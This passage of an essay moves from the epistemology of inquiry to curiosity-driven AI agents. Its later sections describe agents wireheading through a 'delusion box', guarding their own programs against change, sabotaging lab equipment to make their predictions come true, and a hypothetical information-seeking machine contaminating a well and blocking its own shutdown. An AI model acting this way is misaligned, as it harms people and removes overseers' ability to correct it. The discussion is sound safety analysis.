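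The case matters especially to Weatherson because he thinks knowledge depends partly on a person's interests. On his account, someone knows a statement only if she can use it as a starting point in every inquiry she is conducting or ought to be conducting, without being open to the criticism that it might be false. Suppose two people act on the same true belief without checking it, at some risk to others. One was too busy with a rescue to check, and the other was reading social media. Weatherson's account implies that the rescuer knows and the other person does not, even if they have the same evidence.

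A person can therefore lose knowledge by opening a question. Weatherson imagines a historian, Tori, who has noticed anomalies in old documents and spends her spare time investigating whether the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067. While she is inquiring into this, she does not know that the battle was in 1066, even when she is doing a routine job in which everyone takes the date for granted. He finds this result unwelcome but thinks the alternatives are worse.

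If knowledge is a proper starting point for inquiry, the surgeon should apparently be able to start from "It is the left kidney" and end her inquiry there. Weatherson replies that people often have good reasons to leave some of their knowledge out of an inquiry. Suppose a man weighs his coffee beans on his best scales, which read 24 grams, and wonders whether the scales still work. He should not rely on that reading to check them, even if he knows it is correct. He should weigh the beans on another set, even a slightly worse one. Following the philosopher Guido Melchior, Weatherson says that the purpose of checking is to make a belief sensitive, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. Reading the notes makes the surgeon's belief more sensitive, because she would find out if she had misremembered.

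Weatherson describes other people who seem to inquire into what they know:

- An inspector makes a random visit to a business that he found in good order a few days ago.
- A scientist knows that a theory is true for reasons that would not persuade her colleagues, and collects data that they can reproduce.
- A professor who has forgotten who is giving the afternoon's talk looks it up, although he could have remembered if he had thought hard enough.
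- Someone who has learned from a trusted friend that eating meat is wrong goes through the arguments to understand why.

The inspector and the scientist are better examples than the surgeon. The surgeon wants a sensitive belief because busy surgeons sometimes misremember. She therefore seems to be checking because she might be wrong, and on Weatherson's account that should count against her knowing. Weatherson separates the reason for starting an inquiry from what a person may rely on once it has begun, but in the surgeon's case the possibility of a mistake explains both why she checks and why she cannot rely on her memory. The scientist would need her data even if there were no chance she was mistaken.

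Weatherson also imagines a surgeon who goes back to the notes seventeen times. The nurse's excuse no longer works, and Weatherson suspects that anyone who thinks people should sometimes not act on what they know will struggle to explain why. The value of information can explain it. Suppose the surgeon misremembers one case in a thousand and, independently, misreads the notes one time in a thousand. The first look reduces her risk of removing the wrong kidney from one in a thousand to about one in a million. A second look can remove only the remaining risk, so it is worth about a thousandth as much as the first and takes just as long.

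Elise Woodard and Falbo have independently argued that inquiry aims at improving one's epistemic position. A person can know something without being in the best possible position, so she may still have something to gain from inquiring. This view fits both the surgeon and the person who wants to understand why eating meat is wrong. If inquiry aimed only at knowledge, as Kelp holds, both would already have what they were looking for.

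But an aim of improvement does not determine when the surgeon should stop, because even the seventeenth look might help a little. If the aim were knowledge, she could stop once she knew, but sometimes she should keep checking even then. Her reason to stop comes from a practical comparison between the danger of a mistake and the harm of keeping the patient under anaesthetic longer.

### Rules for answering and none for asking

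Thomas Kelly distinguishes practical from epistemic norms with an example that Friedman discusses. Someone hears a strange noise behind him, turns round, and sees a cat. Kelly thinks it was instrumentally rational for him to turn round, because he wanted to know what had made the noise. Once he sees the cat, it is epistemically rational for him to believe that the cat made it.

As Falbo recounts, Kelly also imagined someone who always believes exactly what it is rational for her to believe but never does the thinking needed to reach her goals. If norms of inquiry are practical, she breaks no epistemic norm.

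Carolina Flores and Elise Woodard disagree, because people do criticise lazy inquirers on epistemic grounds. In an example Falbo adapts from them, Claudia reads on a blog about trendy diets that putting coconut oil in coffee is healthy, and believes it without looking further. Falbo answers that Claudia's fault is her belief, since nobody would criticise her if she had suspended judgement.

The health officer is a harder case. If she suspended judgement about the well for a year and never ordered a test, people would blame her for the patients she failed to protect, even if her credences matched her evidence throughout. If the well were disused and nobody had fallen ill, hardly anyone would object. This supports Falbo's view that the duty to inquire is practical.

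A system with only epistemic norms would therefore have rules for answering questions but none for asking them. Once the laboratory had tested the water, the system would assign the right posterior probability to the hypothesis that the well was the source. If asked, it could also say what a further test would probably show. But none of its rules would require it to order that test, or to wonder about the well rather than the grain.

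Reclassifying ZIP as an epistemic norm would not fill this gap, because ZIP applies only to those who want to figure something out. A system that wanted no answers could comply with it by doing nothing. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen allows that people can have reasons to inquire into questions that do not interest them. An employee who does not care when the staff meeting is may still have a reason to find out, but that reason comes from her reason to do her job well.

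## What character and commitment good inquiry requires

Rules about what to believe don't oblige anyone to begin an inquiry. Philosophers who study intellectual character try to explain what moves people to inquire, and to do it well, by traits such as curiosity, patience, or a willingness to risk years of work on a guess.

The oldest puzzle about starting an inquiry comes from Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks how Socrates will look for virtue if he does not know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he came across it. Socrates restates the challenge as a dilemma, which Haslanger, in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, quotes in a modern translation. In outline:

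1. Either you know what you are looking for or you do not.
2. If you know it, you have no need to look.
3. If you do not know it, you do not know what to look for.
4. So nobody can search for anything.

Plato has Socrates answer that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to remember it. Socrates tests this on a slave boy by asking how long the sides of a square must be for it to have twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy says four feet, which makes the area four times as large, and then three feet, which is still too long. He admits that he does not know. After more questions, he sees that the diagonal of the first square gives the right length. Few philosophers have accepted that the boy was remembering a past life. But Socrates is most confident of his claim about character, that people who think they ought to inquire will be better, braver and less idle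 than people who think inquiry is useless.

### Polanyi on seeing a problem

Michael Polanyi thought the dilemma would be sound if all knowledge could be put into words. He answered it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by arguing that people can know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail while relying on the feeling of the handle in her palm, and a pianist who starts attending to his fingers falters. In what Polanyi called tacit knowing, a person relies on many clues, some of which she could not identify, to attend to what they jointly mean.

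According to Polanyi (1964), in *Commitment to Science*, a scientist with a good problem partly understands something hidden and strives to complete that understanding. Searchers differ in how much they know beforehand. In *Problem Solving*, Polanyi (1957) compares looking for a mislaid fountain pen, which its owner could describe in detail, with trying to recall a forgotten name and with looking for a crossword answer known only through its clues. He groups mathematical problems with the crossword.

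Polanyi's argument soon met the simple objection that the dilemma can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowing, first in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) and then from Herbert Simon. Simon rejected the dilemma's second step because you can know exactly what would count as a solution without having one. As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Simon thought a searcher needs only a way to generate candidates and a test to recognise a solution. For example, to look for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, she can go through the even numbers and test each one.

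Simon was right about the paradox, but a generator and a test are not much use when there are too many candidates. Polanyi's example is a sliding-square puzzle with 20,922,789,888,000 arrangements. Inspecting one a minute would take about 40 million years (his paper mistakenly gives 4 million). Simon's answer was that searchers use rules of thumb, and that these can be stated. Chuma and colleagues think recent machines support only the first half of this answer. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose steps in a proof and an exact checker to test them. It proved 9 of 353 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models' learned weights guide its proposals, and nobody can write out that guidance as rules. This gives Polanyi some support, although it also suggests that a searcher can have an inarticulate sense of where to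 look without any passion for the answer.

### Passion, risk and commitment

Polanyi thought passion was essential to inquiry. He wrote that nothing is a problem unless it "puzzles and worries somebody". He quotes the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose pupils asked in jest how to become like him. Pavlov told them to get up with their problem, eat breakfast with it and dream about it. Polanyi also describes one of Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which had failed to reach bananas outside its cage and gone off to play. Ten minutes later it noticed a stick on the roof of the cage and went for it at once. Polanyi thought the animal had kept the problem at the back of its mind, ready for anything that might help.

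Choosing a problem is also risky, because the scientist has to estimate the difficulty of something nobody has done yet. If the problem is too hard, she wastes money and her own and her colleagues' work, and if it is too easy, she wastes her talent. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) denies that any rules account for how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry.

Polanyi calls the health officer's stance "commitment". She asserts something on grounds she cannot fully spell out, knowing she may be wrong, and claims that it holds for everyone. *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* quotes a passage of *Personal Knowledge* in which he describes understanding as "a responsible act claiming universal validity". The claim to universal validity is meant to distinguish commitment from preference. A person may prefer tea for no reason, but a health officer who stakes her reputation on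 the well is answerable to facts that do not depend on her.

Polanyi's view is nearly the opposite of Peirce's view that full belief has no place in science. Polanyi describes well how people keep going for years without proof, but commitment does not make a guess more likely to be right. Le Verrier, for example, was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan. Polanyi accepts that such a surmise can be false, but he offers the inquirer no way to tell a true one from a false one.

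### Virtues of inquiry

Virtue epistemologists study the qualities that make someone good at getting knowledge. Reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa include any dependable ability, like good eyesight or a sound memory. Responsibilists focus on character traits, such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage.

Linda Zagzebski, a responsibilist, argued in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) that an intellectual virtue has two components. The person must have a characteristic motive, which comes from wanting contact with reality, and must reliably achieve what the motive aims at. An open-minded person wants to give new ideas a fair hearing and usually does. Someone who wants to be fair but always finds a reason to dismiss new ideas lacks the virtue, and so does someone who listens fairly only to please her employer.

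Jason Baehr, in *Cultivating Good Minds*, describes intellectual virtues as the character traits of a good thinker or learner. He groups nine of them by when they are needed. Curiosity, autonomy and humility get an inquiry started; attentiveness, carefulness and thoroughness keep it on course; and open-mindedness, courage and tenacity help when it runs into trouble. On his account, a good inquirer need not reliably succeed. If a demon fed a careful and honest inquirer false evidence all her life, she would be unlucky but still a good inquirer.

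Lani Watson has written about inquisitiveness, the virtue closest to the start of an inquiry. On her account, an inquisitive person is motivated and able to ask good questions sincerely. Watson (2018) treats this ability as a teachable skill that includes judging what to ask, whom to ask, and when and how to ask it. The officer might have the right question about drinking water and still learn nothing by putting it to a grieving family on the day of a funeral. In *Cultivating Curiosity in the Information Age*, Watson (2022) calls inquisitiveness a restricted form of curiosity, because a curious person might simply watch without asking anything.

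Christopher Hookway studied how people evaluate their own inquiries while conducting them. The officer has to judge whether she has checked enough, and whether an odd result deserves another day. If she had a rule for this, she would still have to judge whether it fitted her case, and a second rule for applying the first would raise the same question. Kant had made a similar point about rules in general, as Polanyi notes. Hookway concluded that reflection has to stop somewhere, and that it stops in the right place only if the right things bother her. A nagging doubt makes her look again before she can say what is wrong. If she has been badly brought up as an inquirer, she will be bothered by the wrong things or by nothing at all.

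### The indifferent investigator

Suppose the town hires an investigator for a fixed fee. He is not curious about this outbreak or anything else, and he will soon forget it. But he is superb at his job. He notices the one sick family that has its own well, distrusts a laboratory result that arrives too quickly, and stops when the best investigators would stop. Over twenty years he has traced as many outbreaks as a colleague who cares deeply about each one.

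For Zagzebski and Baehr, an investigator who looks for the source of a town's illness but does not value knowledge lacks the virtues of a good inquirer. Watson could credit him with the skill of good questioning but not with inquisitiveness. A reliabilist can reply that he has everything an inquiry needs, just as an archer who shoots only for wages may be as good as one who loves archery. The patients need him to find the source of their illness, whether or not he enjoys finding it.

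Hookway's argument shows that the investigator needs a sense of when something is wrong that he cannot reduce to rules. It does not show that he needs feelings about his work, which he appears to lack. *A Sensitivity to Good Questions* (2015) argues that good questions can come from unreflective processes, and that a trained inquirer responds automatically to cues for doubt. Just as a bored driver can brake for a child, an indifferent person could have that kind of training.

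He might not stay as good as his colleague. Like Köhler's chimpanzee, she might notice a clue on her day off, when he would not be thinking about the case. And if the town paid him for each case he closed, he would have a reason to blame the first plausible well. These are good reasons to prefer the colleague, but a reliabilist can accept them, because they are reasons to expect him to be less reliable. They make the motive valuable as a means to success, whereas Zagzebski thinks the motive is part of what makes the inquirer good.

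Indifference may even help inquiry. According to Chuma and colleagues, when researchers showed people their own arguments as if they were someone else's, more than half rejected them. People are less critical of reasoning they want to be right. The colleague who lies awake may have become attached to her theory about the well, while the investigator has no theory. A responsibilist would answer, correctly, that loving one's theory is different from loving the truth. But the two often occur together, and it is hard to stake a career on a problem without getting fond of one's solution.

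Responsibilists have a stronger case when they say that the colleague is more admirable. Most people would rather their children grew up like her. But this judges her as a person, and an investigator's motives don't make the tracing of an outbreak any better or worse. To inquire well into a question somebody else has set, an investigator seems to need only the skill and some reason to use it, which in his case is the fee. He would have investigated spoiled grain just as readily if the town had asked him to. The well is worth investigating because of the town's concern for the sick, rather than any concern of his.

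### Moods and majorities

Both sides assume that people have stable intellectual traits, which situationists dispute. Alfano, in *Expanding the situationist challenge to responsibilist virtue epistemology*, argues that three claims cannot all be true: that many people know quite a lot, that knowledge comes from exercising responsibilist virtues, and that few people have such virtues. The reason given for the third claim is that trivial circumstances change how people think.

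Psychologists have found some large effects of this kind.

- In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. Alone, they were wrong less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, students went along with it about 37% of the time. If a single other person gave the right answer, their errors fell to about a quarter of that.
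- In 1987, Alice Isen and her colleagues gave students a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it would not drip on the floor. (The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf.) Of those who had just watched a few minutes of comedy, 75% solved it, compared with 20% of those who had watched a neutral film.
- In the standard selection task, people see four cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". They should turn over the vowel and the odd number. Chuma and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which 9% of individuals got it right, but 75% of small groups who could discuss it did.

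In *Epistemic Situationism*, Alfano infers that people's traits are narrow, such as being creative while in a good mood or brave when at least one other person dissents. He adds that people who are called curious tend to behave more curiously, so praising someone for a virtue they lack may help them develop it.

The evidence varies in quality. Researchers have repeated Asch's experiment many times with similar results, but Isen's groups were small, and many psychological findings of that period have not held up. Discussing a problem with others is also not a trivial circumstance, since it supplies new reasons. Some of Alfano's critics cite studies in which people who want to be accurate reason better, which suggests that motives make a difference.

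Even taken at face value, the results do not favour reliabilists over responsibilists, because a student who can solve the candle problem only after watching a comedy does not have a very reliable skill either. The results do suggest that an officer who wants good questions from her staff should pay attention to how they meet as well as whom she hires. Cabral goes further and treats inquisitiveness as a virtue that a whole community can have, depending on how well its members deal with one another as inquirers.

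### Judgement in machines

Some philosophers regard artificial intelligence as an excellent investigator with no interest in the answer. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). He uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel. The University of Toronto summarises his idea of judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn. For Smith, a system that judges must care whether its picture of the world is right, and be ready to give it up when it does not fit the world.

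Machines have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had left open, so much difficult inquiry evidently does not require judgement in this sense, unless the machines have it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's conception is highly idealised. Asch's students, for example, would not always have met it. Smith's conception may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but it does not settle when people should use such systems.

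Whether a machine can have intellectual virtues depends largely on whether a virtue includes a motive. Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI Algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, defines virtues functionally, as behaviour like that of a virtuous person, and concludes that machines can probably exceed people in some virtues, such as being unbiased. Van Eyghen expects people to keep an advantage in creativity and intellectual autonomy, though the new proofs make the advantage in creativity less certain. *Virtuous AI?* (2024) allows that a machine might have virtues if a virtue is only a stable and reliable disposition, but finds this highly unlikely on Thomas Aquinas's richer conception.

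Chuma and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells the memory hardware their paper promotes, argue that machines which pass results only to one another fall short even by Sosa's standards. Sosa reserves his highest grade of knowledge for people who also competently assess the risk of going wrong. A proof checker checks the finished proof, but nothing in the system assesses how far to trust the sense of direction that led to it, or what that sense of direction missed. This is a fair criticism of particular designs, but they lack a further skill that Chuma and colleagues do not claim is impossible for every machine.

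*The Polite Liar* (2025) calls current language models epistemically immodest because they assert as much as the conversation allows, even when they have little evidence. It suggests rewarding them for stating their uncertainty accurately and for declining to answer when evidence is missing.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also judge machines by what they do. If a system is reliably truthful, humble and willing to revise its views, they count it as doing the work of a virtuous person, whatever its internal states. Yet they say that today's systems do not seek the truth, because they pursue accuracy mainly as a means to something else, and they want developers to instil a drive to look for information. The two positions are consistent if the drive matters only because it makes the behaviour more dependable. Marchal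 and colleagues describe a model that checks whether a citation exists because its reward depends on factual accuracy. This model is like the investigator whom the town pays for each case he closes. It would have no reason to check if invented citations earned the same reward.

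## Machines rewarded for learning something new

A hired investigator inquires because someone pays him. Computer scientists have tried rewarding a machine for the learning itself. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and gets a number, its reward, after each action. It learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward in the long run. Nobody has to show it the right actions, but it can learn only from rewards it comes across.

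This is hard when rewards are rare. In a standard test, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the agent driving it gets a reward only when the car escapes. An agent that tries actions at random almost never gets that far. Researchers therefore add a bonus for meeting something new:

total reward = task reward + η × bonus,

where η determines how much the bonus counts.

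### Error, improvement and information

There are three main ways to calculate the bonus.

- Prediction error: the agent predicts what it will observe next, and the bonus is (observation − prediction)².
- Improvement in prediction: the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward the error before learning minus the error after it. In a later version, the bonus is the number of bits that the agent saves in describing its whole history once it has updated its model.
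- Information gain: the bonus is the distance between the agent's old and new beliefs about how its environment works, Σ P_new(θ) × log₂(P_new(θ) / P_old(θ)), where θ runs over the hypotheses. Averaged over the possible observations, this is Lindley's expected information gain.

A noisy television shows why the choice matters. Suppose the screen turns black or white at random every second. The agent starts by treating every proportion of white screens as equally likely, and half of the screens so far have been white. Its best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for white, which has a squared error of 0.25 whether the next screen is black or white.

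| Screens seen | Prediction error | Expected improvement in squared error | Expected information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.0015 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.0000002 | 0.0007 |

An agent given a bonus for prediction error receives 0.25 a second for as long as it watches the television. It would receive nothing in a room it can predict perfectly, so it keeps watching. The other two bonuses shrink towards zero as the agent watches, so it can soon get more reward anywhere it still has something to learn.

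In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) tested this kind of shrinking reward. Their agent counted how often each outcome followed each action and used the counts to estimate probabilities. In one version, its only reward was the total change in these estimates. Each new observation changes an estimate less than the one before, so the reward eventually runs out even in a completely random place.

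The larger test environment had 100 states. In 99 of them, every action had a fixed result, while in the other one, every action led to a random state. Nearly everything worth learning was therefore in that state, and the agent learned to go straight there. It needed about 26 million steps to learn almost all the probabilities, compared with 1.6 billion for random exploration. In a smaller environment, it did worse than random exploration for the first few thousand steps because it first had to find out where it could learn anything.

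Counting works only in small environments. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, and rewarded the agent based on an estimate of how much that distribution changed. The agent did much better than random exploration at getting the car out of the valley and at other tasks with rare rewards. The paper also showed that, if the approximation is exact, Schmidhuber's compression bonus is the same measure of distance between old and new beliefs, taken in the opposite direction. Using one rather than the other made no significant difference in the experiments.

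Prediction error remained a popular reward because it is easy to compute. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents with it as their only reward in 54 environments, including many Atari video games. The agents often scored well anyway, probably because game designers reward players for reaching new places. But adding a television to a maze greatly slowed their learning.

The same year, Burda's group introduced random network distillation, in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly generated network that takes the current screen as input. The screen fully determines the output, and the agent's error is large only for unfamiliar screens. The method averaged 8,152 points in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Within a year, a method called Go-Explore averaged over 43,000. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) explains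 that Go-Explore returns to promising states and explores from there, while Plan2Explore, from 2020, uses a model of the world to look for states about which the agent is uncertain.

### Agents that want only information

In most of these systems, the bonus is meant to help the agent do a task. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, by the French computer scientist Laurent Orseau, instead describes an agent whose only goal is to gain information by exploring its world completely, so it needs no teacher. It also doesn't have to balance exploring against collecting known rewards, as reinforcement learners normally do, because it is rewarded for exploring.

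Orseau's early agent valued observations that it considered improbable. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives one version of its utility as −log ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability that the agent's mixture of hypotheses gave to its history h. In a world without chance, an observation can be uncertain only if the agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so looking for improbable observations is a good way to learn. But if the world involves chance, an observation can also be improbable because it is noise. Orseau admits in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

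Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by rewarding the agent for reducing uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. They showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. It avoids traps because it would have nothing more to learn there. When Aslanides and colleagues ran both kinds of agent in small grid worlds, the older kind got stuck on noise.

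### The delusion box

An agent that can change its surroundings can also change what its senses report. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world and alters the agent's observations according to a program the agent writes. They ask which of four idealised agents would use the box, and offer arguments rather than full proofs.

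A reinforcement learner would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, which is 1. Suppose it gives the box a probability P of existing, and could otherwise expect an average reward of r. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the rest of the world is as generous as possible. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r).

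If r is 0.5, it will do so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent would also use the box if its goal concerns what it observes. For example, an agent whose goal was to see an empty hospital ward could show itself one. An agent that seeks correct predictions would program the box to produce a simple, repetitive sequence and then predict that sequence. The knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had written itself.

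Orseau concludes in the interview that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. This holds for a box that runs the agent's own program, but not for his early agent if the box can also pass on random noise, because that agent would count the noise as something new. He concedes that staring at the detuned television could count as self-delusion. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a different remedy, which is to define an agent's goals over its model of the world instead of its inputs. An agent that wanted patients to recover would then gain nothing from a picture of an empty ward, as long as its model was accurate.

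The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker both seem to care about the truth, but they have reasons to act in opposite ways. Suppose a town's laboratory gives varied and informative results. An agent rewarded for each correct prediction could break the equipment so that every test comes back negative, much like the biologist who burns a patch of land so that she can predict its future. An agent rewarded for learning would have a reason to repair the equipment.

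Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agents' programs. The reinforcement learner can give itself full reward for as long as it survives, so it now behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program. Survival is not enough for the knowledge-seeker, which still has to learn. But it too has to stop the environment from altering it, since an altered agent might no longer choose informative actions.

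### When exploring is fatal

Storck and colleagues remarked in 1995 that curiosity might "kill the cat". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a version of this for agents that explore to maximise reward. These agents have a very strong guarantee, called asymptotic optimality, that in any environment a computer could simulate, they will eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up.

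1. Suppose that the agent gives up on some course of action, such as jumping off a cliff, after trying it a certain number of times.
2. Some possible environment matches everything that the agent has seen, but would give it the highest reward forever if it tried once more.
3. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try again. The same argument applies after every further attempt, so it never stops trying.
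4. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000.

The agent therefore ends up destroyed or incapacitated, meaning it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly perfect reward forever, but the conclusion holds even without this assumption for the agents of this kind that researchers had already designed. One of them is Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as more inclined to go on an expedition the more it expects to learn from it.

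One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. He was right not to jump, and the theorem is best read as a reason not to demand such a strong guarantee.

An agent that weighs the value of exploring against the reward it would give up can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it will never give a reward. When later rewards count for less, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up and never finds out whether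 the action would have started giving rewards at step 101.

Their own design, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. Eventually it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, who should be a pilot if the task is flying and a surgeon if it is surgery.

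### Curiosity in language models

Researchers have since added curiosity rewards to the training of language models. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers to which the model assigned a low probability. It caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, because the bonus could otherwise encourage improbable nonsense. A second signal, according to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), comes from disagreement among several estimates of how well the model is doing. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also favours unexpected reasoning steps, with a penalty to stop a few very improbable words from dominating the score.

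A language model with an uncapped bonus for novelty would create its own noisy-television problem, because it can always produce a stranger sentence without learning anything from it. The mobile-agent system makes more modest use of uncertainty. When the agent is unsure how to use an unfamiliar app, it looks up information about the app and keeps notes for next time.

### Discovery by surprise

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its collaborators, uses surprise to choose scientific hypotheses. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave the system datasets but no research questions. The system tests each hypothesis in four steps.

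1. A language model proposes a hypothesis that the data could support or undermine.
2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true.
3. Language models write and run a program to test it on the data.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks another 30 times.

The system calculates a degree of belief by dividing the number of "true" answers plus 1 by the total number of answers plus 2. If 24 of the first 30 answers are "true", the prior is 25/32, or 0.78. If only 2 of the next 30 are, the posterior from all 60 answers is 27/62, or 0.44. This counts as a surprise because the belief has crossed 0.5. The system calculates the posterior itself because the model's later answers tend not to reflect its prior. In one check, the model started with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it was given 25 statements for and 25 against, its belief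 dropped to 0.51, whereas combining both sets of answers gave 0.74.

To decide where to look next, AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree and gives each hypothesis H the score

surprises found / visits to H + C × √(2 log(visits to parent) / visits to H).

The surprises include those from hypotheses that were developed from H. The first part of the score is higher for lines of research that have produced many surprises, and the second is higher for those that the system has seldom tried. The constant C sets the balance between the two parts.

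This search found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technical subjects to rate 1,620 findings, and compared Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards based on whether the model labelled a hypothesis surprising, interesting or useful.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
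|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was by far the best way to find results that surprised people, but people rated those results no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues infer that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings may also mean that a result can surprise people without telling them something they want to know.

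*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found that many of the surprises were repeats. The original system asked for the model's prior each time without mentioning what the system had already discovered. Experts judged that earlier findings had largely implied 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. When the researchers showed the model the most relevant earlier results before asking for its prior, about 37% of the surprises disappeared. Storck's agent would not have had this problem, because its reward shrank as its counts grew.

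With only the reward corrected, the search found about as many real surprises as before. It found about 31% more when the researchers also made it skip hypotheses that earlier results had already made either more or less believable, and prefer those least like anything it had tested.

Other systems seek out uncertainty while working on a task that people have set. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) presents HypoExplore, which designs neural networks for recognising images. It keeps a record of its hypotheses about which mechanisms make a design work, and uses that record to choose which uncertain mechanism to test next.

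### Information as a goal

AutoDiscovery is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, because it chooses what to test by favouring results that change the model's beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues call its exploration "goal-free", and nobody does give it a question to answer. The goal does little harm in AutoDiscovery, because the system's experiments are programs that analyse existing data.

An agent with the same goal and more power could be dangerous. Knowledge-seeking agents avoid delusion because they need to learn from the real world, but learning from it also requires them to act on it. Suppose a town rewarded a machine only for information about how a waterborne disease spreads. Contaminating a clean well and counting the sick would be very informative, so the machine would have a reason to do it and to prevent anyone from switching it off before the results came in.

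A reward for information also has to be for information about something. Orseau's agents learn which of a given set of hypotheses is true, and AutoDiscovery looks for surprises in whatever dataset people supply. Ai2 released AutoDiscovery in February 2026, and in its report SiliconANGLE (2026) recalls John Snow, whose map of cholera cases in London showed that contaminated water, not bad air, was spreading the disease. Snow was studying cholera because people were dying of it. His finding surprised many of his contemporaries, but an equally large surprise about the colours of London's front doors would have earned a machine the same reward.

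## Whether a predictor can inquire without goals of its own

A machine rewarded for gaining information could have a reason to run harmful experiments, such as contaminating a well and counting the people who fall sick. A machine that only gives probabilities has no reason to do this or to find anything out at all. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, has proposed Scientist AI, a machine that would help people do research without having goals of its own. Between 2025 and 2026, he and his colleagues changed their account of how it would handle experiments.

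### A machine that proposes experiments

The version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has two main parts. One generates theories about what causes what, and the other answers questions by averaging the predictions of those theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival has to give the data 1,024 times the probability to reach the same posterior.

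The training data separate facts from claims. If a miller says his grain is clean, the data record only that he said so, and the machine has to estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio (2025) explains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people can then ask what the machine itself predicts instead of what a person would say.

Research goes in a cycle. The machine has several theories that fit the data, and a separate network, the experiment generator, proposes experiments to tell them apart. People run the experiments and add the results to the data. The more information an experiment promises about the theories, the more often the generator proposes it. Calculating the gain for every possible experiment would take too long, so the designers would train another network to estimate it, using made-up examples:

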